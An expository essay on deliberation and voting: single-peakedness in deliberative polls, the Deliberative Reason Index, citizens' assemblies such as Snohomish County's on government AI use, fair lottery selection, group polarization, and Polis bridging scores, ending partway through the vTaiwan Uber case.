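In groups of more than a hundred people, a single unusual ranking is enough to prevent perfect single-peakedness, so the researchers looked for the line that fits the most people. Their measure is *S* = *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the number whose rankings fit that line. *S* is 1 if everyone fits, and it is never 0 because every ranking fits some lines. With *k* options and no ties, its minimum is 2ᵏ⁻¹/*k*!, which is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. The neighbours' original rankings of the three plans score 2/3, the minimum, because every line fits only two of the three owners.

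Across the 13 issues, *S* rose by 0.10 on average, and it rose on 11 of them. The size of the change depended on how much attention the public had already paid to the issue:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | *S* before | *S* after | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
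| Moderate (electricity goals) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (airport, both monarchy issues) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The last two columns leave out three of the electricity issues because the surveys had too few factual questions about them. On the other ten issues, the researchers split the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly after the weekend.

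The largest rise in *S*, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the options ranged naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the three well-known issues, *S* started high and barely changed. Each of these issues had only three options, which gives *S* a high minimum, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

On all ten issues, *S* rose among the better informed, and it either rose less or fell among the less informed. This suggests that people were learning about the issue and not only copying politicians, although the better informed may have differed in other ways. In the Australian poll, *S* rose from 0.79 to 0.88 among the better informed and fell from 0.86 to 0.68 among the rest. The line that fitted most people had changed during the weekend, and many of the less informed still had rankings that fitted the old line.

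The New Haven poll also included an experiment in which half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, most or all of the rise in *S* on tax sharing came while that group was discussing it. This makes it unlikely that the briefing papers or the news had caused the change before the weekend.

Participants did not simply converge on the same favourite, since first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, 103 people initially favoured new wind or solar plants, and no other option had more than 25 supporters. After the weekend, 115 people favoured conservation, 65 wind or solar and 44 something else, yet *S* rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

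Part of the rise in *S* may have come simply from people making up their minds. Somebody without a clear favourite does not count as single-peaked, and the number of people in that poll with a clear favourite rose from 149 to 224. This can't be the whole explanation, because in another of the Texas polls 215 people had a clear favourite both before and after, and *S* still rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

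A more important limitation is that all 13 issues had a majority winner both before and after the discussion. The discussions probably made cycles less likely by bringing preferences closer to a line, but there were no actual cycles to remove. Riker wrote in 1982 that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee a consistent result, though he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that many important issues receive little public attention, so the effect could still matter for those issues.

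### When one line is not enough

People can agree on which dimension matters and still have no shared way to order the options along it, or have preferences that don't follow that order. The economist Jonathan Aldred pointed out that hair colour is a dimension with no natural order. Hair length has an order, but someone may like very short and very long hair and dislike everything in between. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, reply that List's second and third claims exclude such cases, but argue that the three claims together require far more of people than they appear to.

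If discussion leads everyone to judge the options only by productivity, they will all choose the most productive one. For people to disagree along a single dimension, each end must represent a value they can reasonably defend, such as productivity at one end and fairness at the other. They must also treat these values as exact opposites, so that one option is more productive than another if and only if it is less fair, and they must agree on what each policy would do. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meeting these conditions may be harder than agreeing on the answer, and that it leaves little room for people who see the issue differently.

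The electricity example works only because gas is cleaner and more expensive than coal, and wind is cleaner and more expensive than gas. Suppose a town could also insulate its houses, which costs more than coal but less than gas and pollutes less than all three. Someone who cares only about cost will rank coal first, then insulation, gas and wind. Someone who cares only about pollution will rank insulation first, then wind, gas and coal. No line fits both rankings, even though the two people agree on all the facts and that the issue is cost against pollution.

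This objection weakens the three-step explanation more than it weakens the polling results, because *S* rose whatever the reason. But even after a weekend of discussion, *S* never exceeded 0.81, so on every issue at least 19% of participants did not fit the most popular line.

Many issues also have more than one dimension. The economist Dennis Mueller thought single-peakedness was plausible enough on a one-dimensional issue, but he found it implausible that issues have only one dimension. With two dimensions, the median result fails. Suppose the three owners must choose how many sheds and parking spaces to build. Ana wants neither, so that the whole plot can be a garden. Ben wants four sheds and no parking, and Chloe wants four parking spaces and no sheds. On a graph with sheds on one axis and parking spaces on the other, each owner prefers whichever plan is closer to their favourite.

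The median numbers of sheds and parking spaces are both zero, so Ana gets her garden if they settle the two questions separately. But Ben and Chloe would rather have one shed and one parking space. Ana and Ben would then rather drop the parking space and keep the shed. Ana and Chloe, however, prefer the pure garden to a garden with one shed, which returns the group to where it started. In the 1970s, the political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield generalised Condorcet's paradox to choices of this kind.

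Discussion can even create a cycle. If Ben had first worried about his cellar and then been reassured by an engineer, he would have moved the car park from last place to second, and the majority cycle would have appeared. In the computer simulations that Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) report in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. This happened whether or not the participants came to share a dimension, so seeing an issue in the same way may not help people much if they hardly listen to one another.

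Rafiee Rad and Roy also question whether single-peakedness is the right goal when people may rank options as tied. They argue that a group then needs single-plateaued preferences, in which several neighbouring options can share first place and preference declines on either side. In their simulations, discussion tended to bring preferences closer to this pattern. But they argue that the standard explanation, in which people first agree on a dimension and then rank the options consistently with it, does not apply to single-plateaued preferences.

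### Conflict and meta-consensus

Other critics object to the search for agreement itself. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every political consensus excludes somebody and reflects who holds power. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their positions and accept each other's right to do so, rather than try to dissolve conflict. The philosopher Iris Marion Young warned that when a discussion aims at the common good, privileged people are likely to define it, and others have to set their own experience aside. She also thought a preference for calm, orderly argument favours people who have learned to speak that way.

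In the paper that describes the Colorado dialogue on AIDS, Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that groups should aim for meta-consensus. Members can accept each other's values as legitimate, find each other's beliefs credible and agree on which options are worth considering, while still disagreeing about what to choose. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where each side can accept the other's British or Irish identity as a valid concern without sharing it. According to *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019), a working paper from the same line of research, disagreement "can (and should) still occur".

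This is a good answer to the charge that deliberation must end in a single opinion, but a less convincing answer to Young, because a group can also silence people when it decides what the issue is about. If the five neighbours agree that the question is how many parking spaces to build, an owner who would rather sell the plot will find that her preferred option is not on their line, and the others may not notice that they have excluded her.

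### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer argues in *Intersubjective Reasoning and the Formation of Metaconsensus* that researchers can observe whether a discussion has produced this kind of result, because the more similarly people see an issue, the more similar their preferences should be. If two neighbours have the same concerns but want opposite plans, at least one of them has probably not connected those concerns with the plans.

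The Deliberative Reason Index measures this connection. Participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements about the issue and then rank a set of options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate two correlations, one between their answers to the statements and one between their rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two people's answers follow the same pattern, and −1 means that they follow opposite patterns. Each pair is then plotted as a point on a graph, with one correlation on each axis. A perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal, where the two correlations are equal. Niemeyer and colleagues measure each pair's perpendicular distance from the diagonal, combine the distances into a score for each person, and combine those into a group score. Random answers give a score near 0. In most real cases the score lies between 0 and 1, though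 it can be negative.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, who applies the index to groups of language models, writes it as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between a pair's two correlations).

The gap is the perpendicular distance multiplied by √2. Flechtner says the lowest possible score is −1, but by this formula two people who agree completely on the statements and rank the options in opposite orders would score −3.

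Suppose Ben always cared about keeping his cellar dry but did not realise that paving the plot would flood it. When he finds out, his concerns stay the same and his ranking changes:

| | Correlation of concerns | Correlation of rankings before | Correlation of rankings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
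| Group score | | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Ben and Chloe now disagree more about the plans than before, but the score rises sharply because their disagreement more closely matches the difference in their concerns.

In one real example, a citizens' jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors responded to statements, including one that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options, from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. At the start they agreed fairly well on the statements but not on the options, and their score was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims by environmental and development interests, which had divided people who had much in common. After four days the score was 0.49, and the jurors agreed about as much on the options as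 on the statements.

The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Taking part raised a participant's score by about 0.11 on average. Two control groups answered the surveys without deliberating. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in one and rose from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other.

Preparing participants at the start made the biggest difference. The researchers graded each forum's preparation on five levels, from almost no introductions to sessions in which participants worked out their own rules for discussion and practised mindfulness. Each extra level went with a score about 0.08 higher. The largest fall, from 0.14 to 0.02, was at the Australian Citizens' Parliament, which had the least preparation. Preparation seemed to help most with complex issues. On these issues, having direct influence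 over a decision seemed to make participants' reasoning worse, perhaps because they began to argue tactically.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that a rising score doesn't just show people giving in to the group, because the score would fall if people adopted the group's preferred option without changing their view of the issue. Participants also answer in private, and many pairs who still disagreed after the discussion had moved closer to the diagonal. This evidence is fairly persuasive, but it comes only from Western countries, and only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated completed the surveys needed for the analysis.

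The formula can also count careless answers as consistent. If two people answer carelessly, both of their correlations may be close to zero, which makes the gap between the correlations small and the pair look consistent. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) proposes a modified formula to stop such pairs from inflating the score. The researchers' software, described in *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), now uses an adjusted formula by default, but the results for the 19 forums come from the original one.

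One of these forums, an Australian one on climate change, also gives Mouffe and Young some support. The most committed sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the score of those who remained then improved. A group can therefore appear to reason better together because the people who disagreed most have left, and someone who saw only the final score would not know this.

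Even a perfect score does not guarantee that a group can reach a decision. If the correlation of concerns had been −0.5 for every pair of neighbours, their original rankings would have scored a perfect 1. Each neighbour would still have wanted a different plan, for reasons the others fully understood, and the majority cycle would have remained.

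## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Discussion can clarify people's preferences without producing a decision, so organisers have to plan how it will end. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents learn about an issue, discuss it and finish by writing joint recommendations. A deliberative poll also brings randomly selected people together to talk, but it ends with a private survey.

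Governments use citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, mostly for advice. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023 in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Some organisers call them juries, panels or councils.

### Choosing members by lot

Sortition means filling public roles by lottery, as ancient Athens did. Organisers of modern assemblies usually hold two lotteries. They invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the members from those who volunteer, using quotas so that the group resembles the population.

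In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly on how its government should use AI. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the nonprofit Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It then selected 40 residents who reflected the county's mix of age, gender, race, ethnicity and geography. Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work. Of the 40, 32 came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. The article had the support of a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly.

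People who volunteer for an assembly may differ from those who ignore the invitation, and quotas correct only for the characteristics that organisers measure. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023) reports that in more than one working group of a panel on virtual worlds, about three quarters of the members said they worked in IT or had studied it at university. Organisers can reduce this problem by setting quotas for opinions too. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, included a quota for how concerned people were about climate change.

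Someone also has to decide which groups need quotas and how large to make them. The European Commission's *People-powered Politics* explains that a third of the members of its citizens' panels are aged 16 to 25, well above that group's share of the EU population. This gives more weight to the people who will live longest with the results, but it makes the panel less representative of the public.

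Quotas make it harder to give every volunteer a fair chance. Suppose an organiser needs one man and one woman, with one under 40 and the other older. The volunteers are nine young women, nine older men, one young man and one older woman. A young woman can serve only with an older man, and the young man only with the older woman, so there are 9 × 9 + 1 = 82 valid pairs. If the organiser picks a pair at random, each young woman has a 9 in 82 (11 percent) chance of being chosen, while the young man has a 1 in 82 (1.2 percent) chance.

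The organiser can fix this by choosing the young man and the older woman together 10 percent of the time, and otherwise drawing one of the young women and one of the older men. Every volunteer then has a 10 percent chance of being chosen.

Real assemblies have far too many valid combinations of volunteers to list. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues solved the general problem in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). Their algorithm finds a collection of panels that meet all the quotas and gives each one a probability. It chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. A single draw then picks the whole panel. On data from ten assemblies, this was considerably fairer than organisers' best existing method. By the time the paper appeared, organisers had used it to select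 more than 40 assemblies.

Quotas can prevent the algorithm from giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates, each graduate has a 1 in 16 chance and each non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance.

### From evidence to a draft

Assemblies usually start with evidence. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes an assembly that the radio station's own earlier reporting had helped prompt. On the first weekend, members questioned law and technology specialists, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. The length of the list surprised several members.

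On the second weekend, the participants acted out scenes such as a caller trying to report a heart attack to an obtuse automated operator. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found was wrong more than 15 percent of the time, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5 percent. They also disagreed about whether county staff should have to disclose AI's help with an email or should not use AI for emails at all.

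In larger assemblies, members do most of the drafting in small groups. European panels have about 150 members, who work in groups of around 12. The groups review one another's ideas, but in the 2022–23 panels each group finished only one or two recommendations. Most members therefore had little part in the final wording of most of the text issued in their name.

Facilitators are meant to give everybody a chance to speak and keep the discussion on topic, which also gives them some control over what is discussed. Jessica Rhodes, who joined the Snohomish assembly because she strongly opposed AI, complained to KNKX that the facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. The head of Civic Genius replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on matters the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations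 outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report.

The choice of speakers also matters. No county employees addressed the Snohomish assembly, although it was writing rules for them. The county executive said this protected the assembly's independence, but several members and a councillor who had sponsored the project would have liked to hear from staff.

In Ireland, the government chooses the topic and the prime minister nominates the chair. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes how this worked in the 2022–23 assembly on biodiversity loss, which she chaired. A separate secretariat ran the assembly and streamed every session live. These arrangements make it harder for a department to interfere unnoticed, but the members still answer a question somebody else has set.

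### Where the vote comes back

After weeks of discussion, most assemblies hold a ballot. In Snohomish, the organisers put each recommendation on a large screen and members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed at least 80 percent to pass. The assembly adopted 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a later discussion of the project. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution to a problem, taking accuracy and accountability into account. Each of seven others received more than 95 percent, so at most one of the 29 members did not support it.

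If all 29 members voted, a proposal needed 24 votes, so any six members could block it. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79 percent, which corresponds to 23 votes. The final report still listed proposals that had received between 50 and 80 percent, under the label "broad support", so the council could see what an ordinary majority wanted.

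An 80 percent threshold applies only to the members who remain, so it can overstate how close the original group came to consensus. Here, a recommendation could pass with 24 votes, or 60 percent of the 40 residents originally selected. Members could watch the count change as votes came in, which may have restored some of the social influence that anonymous voting is supposed to remove.

The threshold makes contradictions less likely. If each member's views are consistent, any five proposals that each have more than 80 percent support must be consistent with one another, because at least one member supported all five. This guarantee does not extend to all 35 recommendations together, although most of them are compatible measures such as audits, disclosure and a right of appeal.

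European panels have moved away from thresholds. The panels at the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22 required 70 percent support for a recommendation. In the panels of 2022–23, Bertelsmann Stiftung notes, every recommendation went into the final list, and members only marked how strongly they agreed with it, for example on a scale from 1 to 6. Since members could no longer reject anything in the final vote, the working groups of a dozen people decided what the panel would recommend, and outsiders have less chance of learning how those groups settled their disagreements.

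The latest of these panels, on how to strengthen democracy, ended on 22 November 2026. Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, announced before the last session that the whole panel would vote on and adopt the recommendations (*European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*). The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that around 150 citizens produced 23 recommendations and handed them to Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. It gives no margins, so readers can't tell whether nearly everybody or little more than half of the panel supported a recommendation.

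### What happened to the recommendations

British Columbia's assembly of 2004 had to choose a voting system for the Canadian province. Its 160 ordinary members were a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. After months of study and public hearings, they compared the options in pairs. They voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote over a mixed system. Under the single transferable vote, people rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. The members then voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, and 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote.

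The order of the votes would hardly have changed this result, unlike the neighbours', because an overwhelming majority preferred the single transferable vote to each of the two alternatives.

The provincial government had promised a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed. To pass, the proposal needed 60 percent of the total vote and majorities in 60 percent of the districts. In May 2005, it won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 percent of the total vote, so it failed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 percent.

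The Irish assembly that considered abortion had 99 members and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. An article of the constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to that of the mother, and the members voted on it in several steps:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the article exactly as it was? | 87% no |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | 56% replace or amend, 44% delete |
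| Let parliament make the law, or settle it in the constitution? | 57% parliament, 43% constitution |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy? | 64% yes |

Only the first of these results would have met Snohomish's 80 percent threshold. Under that rule, the Irish assembly would have rejected the existing article without agreeing on a replacement. A high threshold suits a group that can leave out whatever it disagrees about, but it works poorly when the group has to reach a decision.

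A parliamentary committee then considered the assembly's report, and the government proposed a new clause, close to the assembly's recommendation, that allowed parliament to regulate abortion. In May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters accepted it in a referendum. The resulting law permits abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. The assembly's main votes were far from consensus, but it had shown that a large majority of the public would accept a major change.

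The 150 members of the French climate convention of 2019–20 had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 while respecting social justice. They voted on most proposals in bundles, and nearly all the bundles passed by large majorities. Bundling saved time, but members could vote against a bundled measure only by rejecting the whole bundle. The members dropped a proposal for a 28-hour working week, which about 65 percent opposed, and adopted 149 others.

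President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them, including a lower speed limit on motorways. His government weakened or postponed many others before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. When the members met again in February of that year, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

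Governments can more easily accept recommendations in principle than carry them out. According to Ní Shúilleabháin, an Irish parliamentary committee supported all of the biodiversity assembly's recommendations, and the government supported all but ten. This approval doesn't show how much of this the government has carried out.

Approval means even less when a recommendation is very general. In 2025 a European panel on the EU's long-term budget asked for a budget that would reduce inequalities, strengthen competitiveness, protect the environment and respond quickly to crises. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says that many of the panel's recommendations fed into the budget proposal, which the Commission published less than two months after the panel's last session. The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens' Panel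 recommendations* says this is true "on a general level". The document shows that the proposal and the recommendations have much in common, but not that the Commission would have proposed a different budget without the panel.

The Snohomish recommendations are mostly more specific. They ask the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to have an employee check any algorithmic decision that harms someone, and to set up an oversight board. Members presented their report to the county council on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work that month (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, 2026). Councillors told KNKX they would consider turning the recommendations into law.

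### Deliberative polls

The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. It surveys participants before and after they discuss an issue. Between the surveys, they read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts. In the best designs, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussion.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on a text, so they have less reason to give in just to reach a result, and a few stubborn people can't hold up the rest. But the survey still counts everyone equally and reports how many people favour each option, so it closely resembles a non-binding vote. When participants rank several options, the organisers get a preference profile, and someone else has to decide what follows from it. The evidence that discussion makes rankings more single-peaked came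 from deliberative polls.

The best-known recent example is America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues compared them with a control group of 844 in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). On many of the most divisive proposals, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Members of each party also felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards.

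The comparison with the control group makes it unlikely that the news caused these changes, but it can't show which part of the weekend did. Briefing papers, experts, conversations and meals shared with political opponents may all have contributed. People willing to fly to Texas for such an event may also be easier to persuade than those who stayed at home.

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), they report that the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which they attribute to a lasting increase in participants' political engagement. Agreement between the parties is a separate effect and could fade even if people remained more interested in politics.

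Later experiments have moved online, where discussion costs much less. In 2021, a second America in One Room brought together 962 people to discuss climate and energy, with 671 in a control group. Instead of human moderators, software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had said little. Participants' opinions shifted on most of the 72 policy questions. In 2023, about 600 voters discussed electoral reform online, and the parties again moved closer together on several proposals.

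### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

These results would have surprised many psychologists. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed evidence that discussion usually moves groups further in the direction their members already leaned. If most people in a room favour a tax cut, they will hear more arguments for it than against it. They may also want to appear at least as committed as the others, and they grow more confident when others agree with them.

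Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005. They put about 60 people into ten small groups, five from mostly liberal Boulder and five from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the views members gave privately. The gap between the two cities had widened, and members of each group had become more alike.

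Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of the Colorado groups mostly agreed at the start, had to try to reach a group decision, and had no balanced briefing papers or moderator. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues looked for the same movement towards extremes in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue. They found no regular or strong movement of this kind. If anything, groups became very slightly more moderate. Fishkin was one of the researchers, so they had an interest in this result, but the data are extensive and cover many subjects.

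Finnish researchers have tried to separate the effect of mixing people with different views from the effect of moderating their discussion. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä assigned about 200 people to discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, all with moderators and rules for discussion. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), they report that people who had opposed immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to other opponents. Kim Strandberg and colleagues later compared like-minded groups with and without such rules. The groups without rules became more extreme, while the rules reduced or prevented this.

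Moderation therefore seems to matter at least as much as a mix of opinions. This is encouraging, because organisers can train moderators more easily than they can recruit people from every side. But the absence of polarisation doesn't prove that a discussion was fair. If opponents of immigration all move in one direction, even without hearing from supporters, it is reasonable to ask what information they were given.

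### Whose voice counts

The political scientist Lynn Sanders shared Iris Marion Young's worry that calm, orderly argument favours some people over others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), she added that some people may argue as well as everyone else and still not be taken seriously. She cited research on American juries, which found that men and people of higher status tended to talk more and were more likely to lead. Sanders suggested that groups give more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without first having to show that it serves a common purpose.

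In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that the decision rule can affect who speaks. They asked 94 groups of five people to agree on how to redistribute income, varying the number of women and whether decisions required a majority or unanimity. In most groups, women spoke less than their equal share and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when decisions had to be unanimous, so the men needed their consent, and in groups with many women under majority rule.

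The voting rule for an assembly's final ballot may therefore affect its discussions from the first day. Members who know that 80 percent support is enough can ignore a small minority, but they would have to listen to it if the decision had to be unanimous. Quotas usually make women about half of an assembly, but other groups may have only one or two members.

The study of 21 deliberative polls also looked for signs that privileged participants dominated. On average, opinions did not move towards the initial views of men and of richer and better-educated participants, and tended very slightly to move away from them. This is good evidence against the most serious version of Sanders's worry, but it doesn't show that everyone spoke equally or that disadvantaged participants would have chosen the same questions.

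A European research project, EU-CIEMBLY, is trying to change how assemblies conduct their discussions. According to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), the project advises training facilitators to value different ways of speaking, notice differences in power and examine their own assumptions. It is testing this approach in three pilot assemblies. One brings together only people deeply affected by housing insecurity, so that they can talk without better-off members steering the discussion. By Sunstein's argument, such a group might become more extreme, but the Finnish experiments suggest that good moderation can prevent this.

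Even participants may find it hard to say whether they were persuaded or worn down. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI at all. She told KNKX that she came to see its value for services such as translation, and also that stopping it was "completely not an option". Hearing other people's reasons seems to have changed her mind about AI's value, but her belief that it couldn't be stopped may have come more from the list of systems the county had already bought.

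### Fishkin's trilemma

In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin argues that democratic reformers want three things that they can rarely have together. Political equality means that everyone's views count the same. Mass participation means that most of the public takes part. Deliberation means that people seriously weigh competing arguments with good information. Each familiar method gives up one of them:

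| Method | Equality | Mass participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | yes | yes | little |
| Discussions open to all | no | yes, if many come | yes |
| Assembly or deliberative poll | yes | no | yes |

In a referendum, each person has one vote among millions and little reason to spend weeks studying the question. If the government instead invites everyone to discuss it, those with the most time and interest will come. A Snohomish facilitator who used to collect public feedback for a nearby city told KNKX that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented, while younger working families were absent. An assembly chosen by lottery avoids this and gives its members time to learn, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.

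Unlike Arrow's theorem, the trilemma is a claim about practical limits, which enough money might overcome. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a public holiday before national elections on which every voter could earn $150 for a day of organised discussion. No country has tried it. Assemblies also achieve equality only imperfectly, because their members have equal votes but people have only a roughly equal chance of becoming members.

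British Columbia and Ireland tried to avoid the trilemma by having a small group deliberate and then asking everyone to vote. This works well only if the wider public learns something from the small group. Surveys during the 2005 British Columbia campaign found that many voters knew little about the proposed system, and that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Many seem to have trusted it because its members were ordinary people like themselves. Voters who rely on an assembly for this reason are not checking its arguments, so they need to be able to trust the lottery, the choice of experts and the facilitators.

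## Finding statements that opposed groups both accept

A citizens' assembly gives a small group several weekends to study one question. The online platform Polis can include thousands of people, but the median participant across 119 Polis conversations voted on 28 short statements in about four minutes (Gelauff, 2026, *It Takes Three to Converse*). The software then uses the votes to look for statements that people on opposing sides both support.

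Bridging means ranking statements by their support across opposed groups instead of by total support. Aviv Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking as an alternative to social media feeds that promote whatever gets the most reactions. In 2023, he and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to other systems, including Polis. The social network X uses bridging to decide which corrections to show under misleading posts.

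### How Polis scores a statement

The organiser of a conversation asks an open question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but can't reply to anyone else's.

The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describe the calculation in *Polis*:

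1. The software makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where someone has not voted on a statement, it fills in the average of the votes that others cast on it. It leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
2. It reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants' votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
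3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that best separates them.
4. It scores each statement by how likely members of every group are to agree with it.

The developers call this score group-informed consensus. If *A* members of a group agree with a statement and *N* members have voted on it, the software estimates the group's probability of agreeing as (1 + *A*)/(2 + *N*). The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep the first few votes from moving it too far. The score multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

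score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × …

Suppose 100 residents discuss traffic on their high street, and the software finds a group of 70 drivers and a group of 30 cyclists. Everyone votes on these two statements:

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Cyclists who agree | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars should keep full access | 66 | 2 | 68 | 67/72 × 3/32 = 0.09 |
| Deliveries should end by 10 a.m. | 45 | 20 | 65 | 46/72 × 21/32 = 0.42 |

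Full access has more supporters, but the delivery rule scores more than four times as high because a majority of both groups accept it.

Polis therefore still counts votes, but some affect a statement's score more than others. One more agreeing cyclist would add 0.020 to the delivery rule's score, while one more agreeing driver would add only 0.009. The method also violates a counterpart of Arrow's independence condition. The groups depend on how people vote on every statement, so two statements can swap ranks because participants changed their minds about a third statement.

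### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis began in Taiwan in 2015 as part of vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on new laws. Volunteer programmers and activists had set up vTaiwan after protesters occupied the parliament in 2014. Consultations moved from online discussion to face-to-face meetings and then, if the government agreed, to legislation.

One conversation was about how to regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach other people. Close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

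The participants formed two groups. Uber's opponents complained of unfair competition and lax rules, while its supporters praised the service and thought Uber sufficiently regulated. Yet both groups wanted fair regulation and agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. Agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

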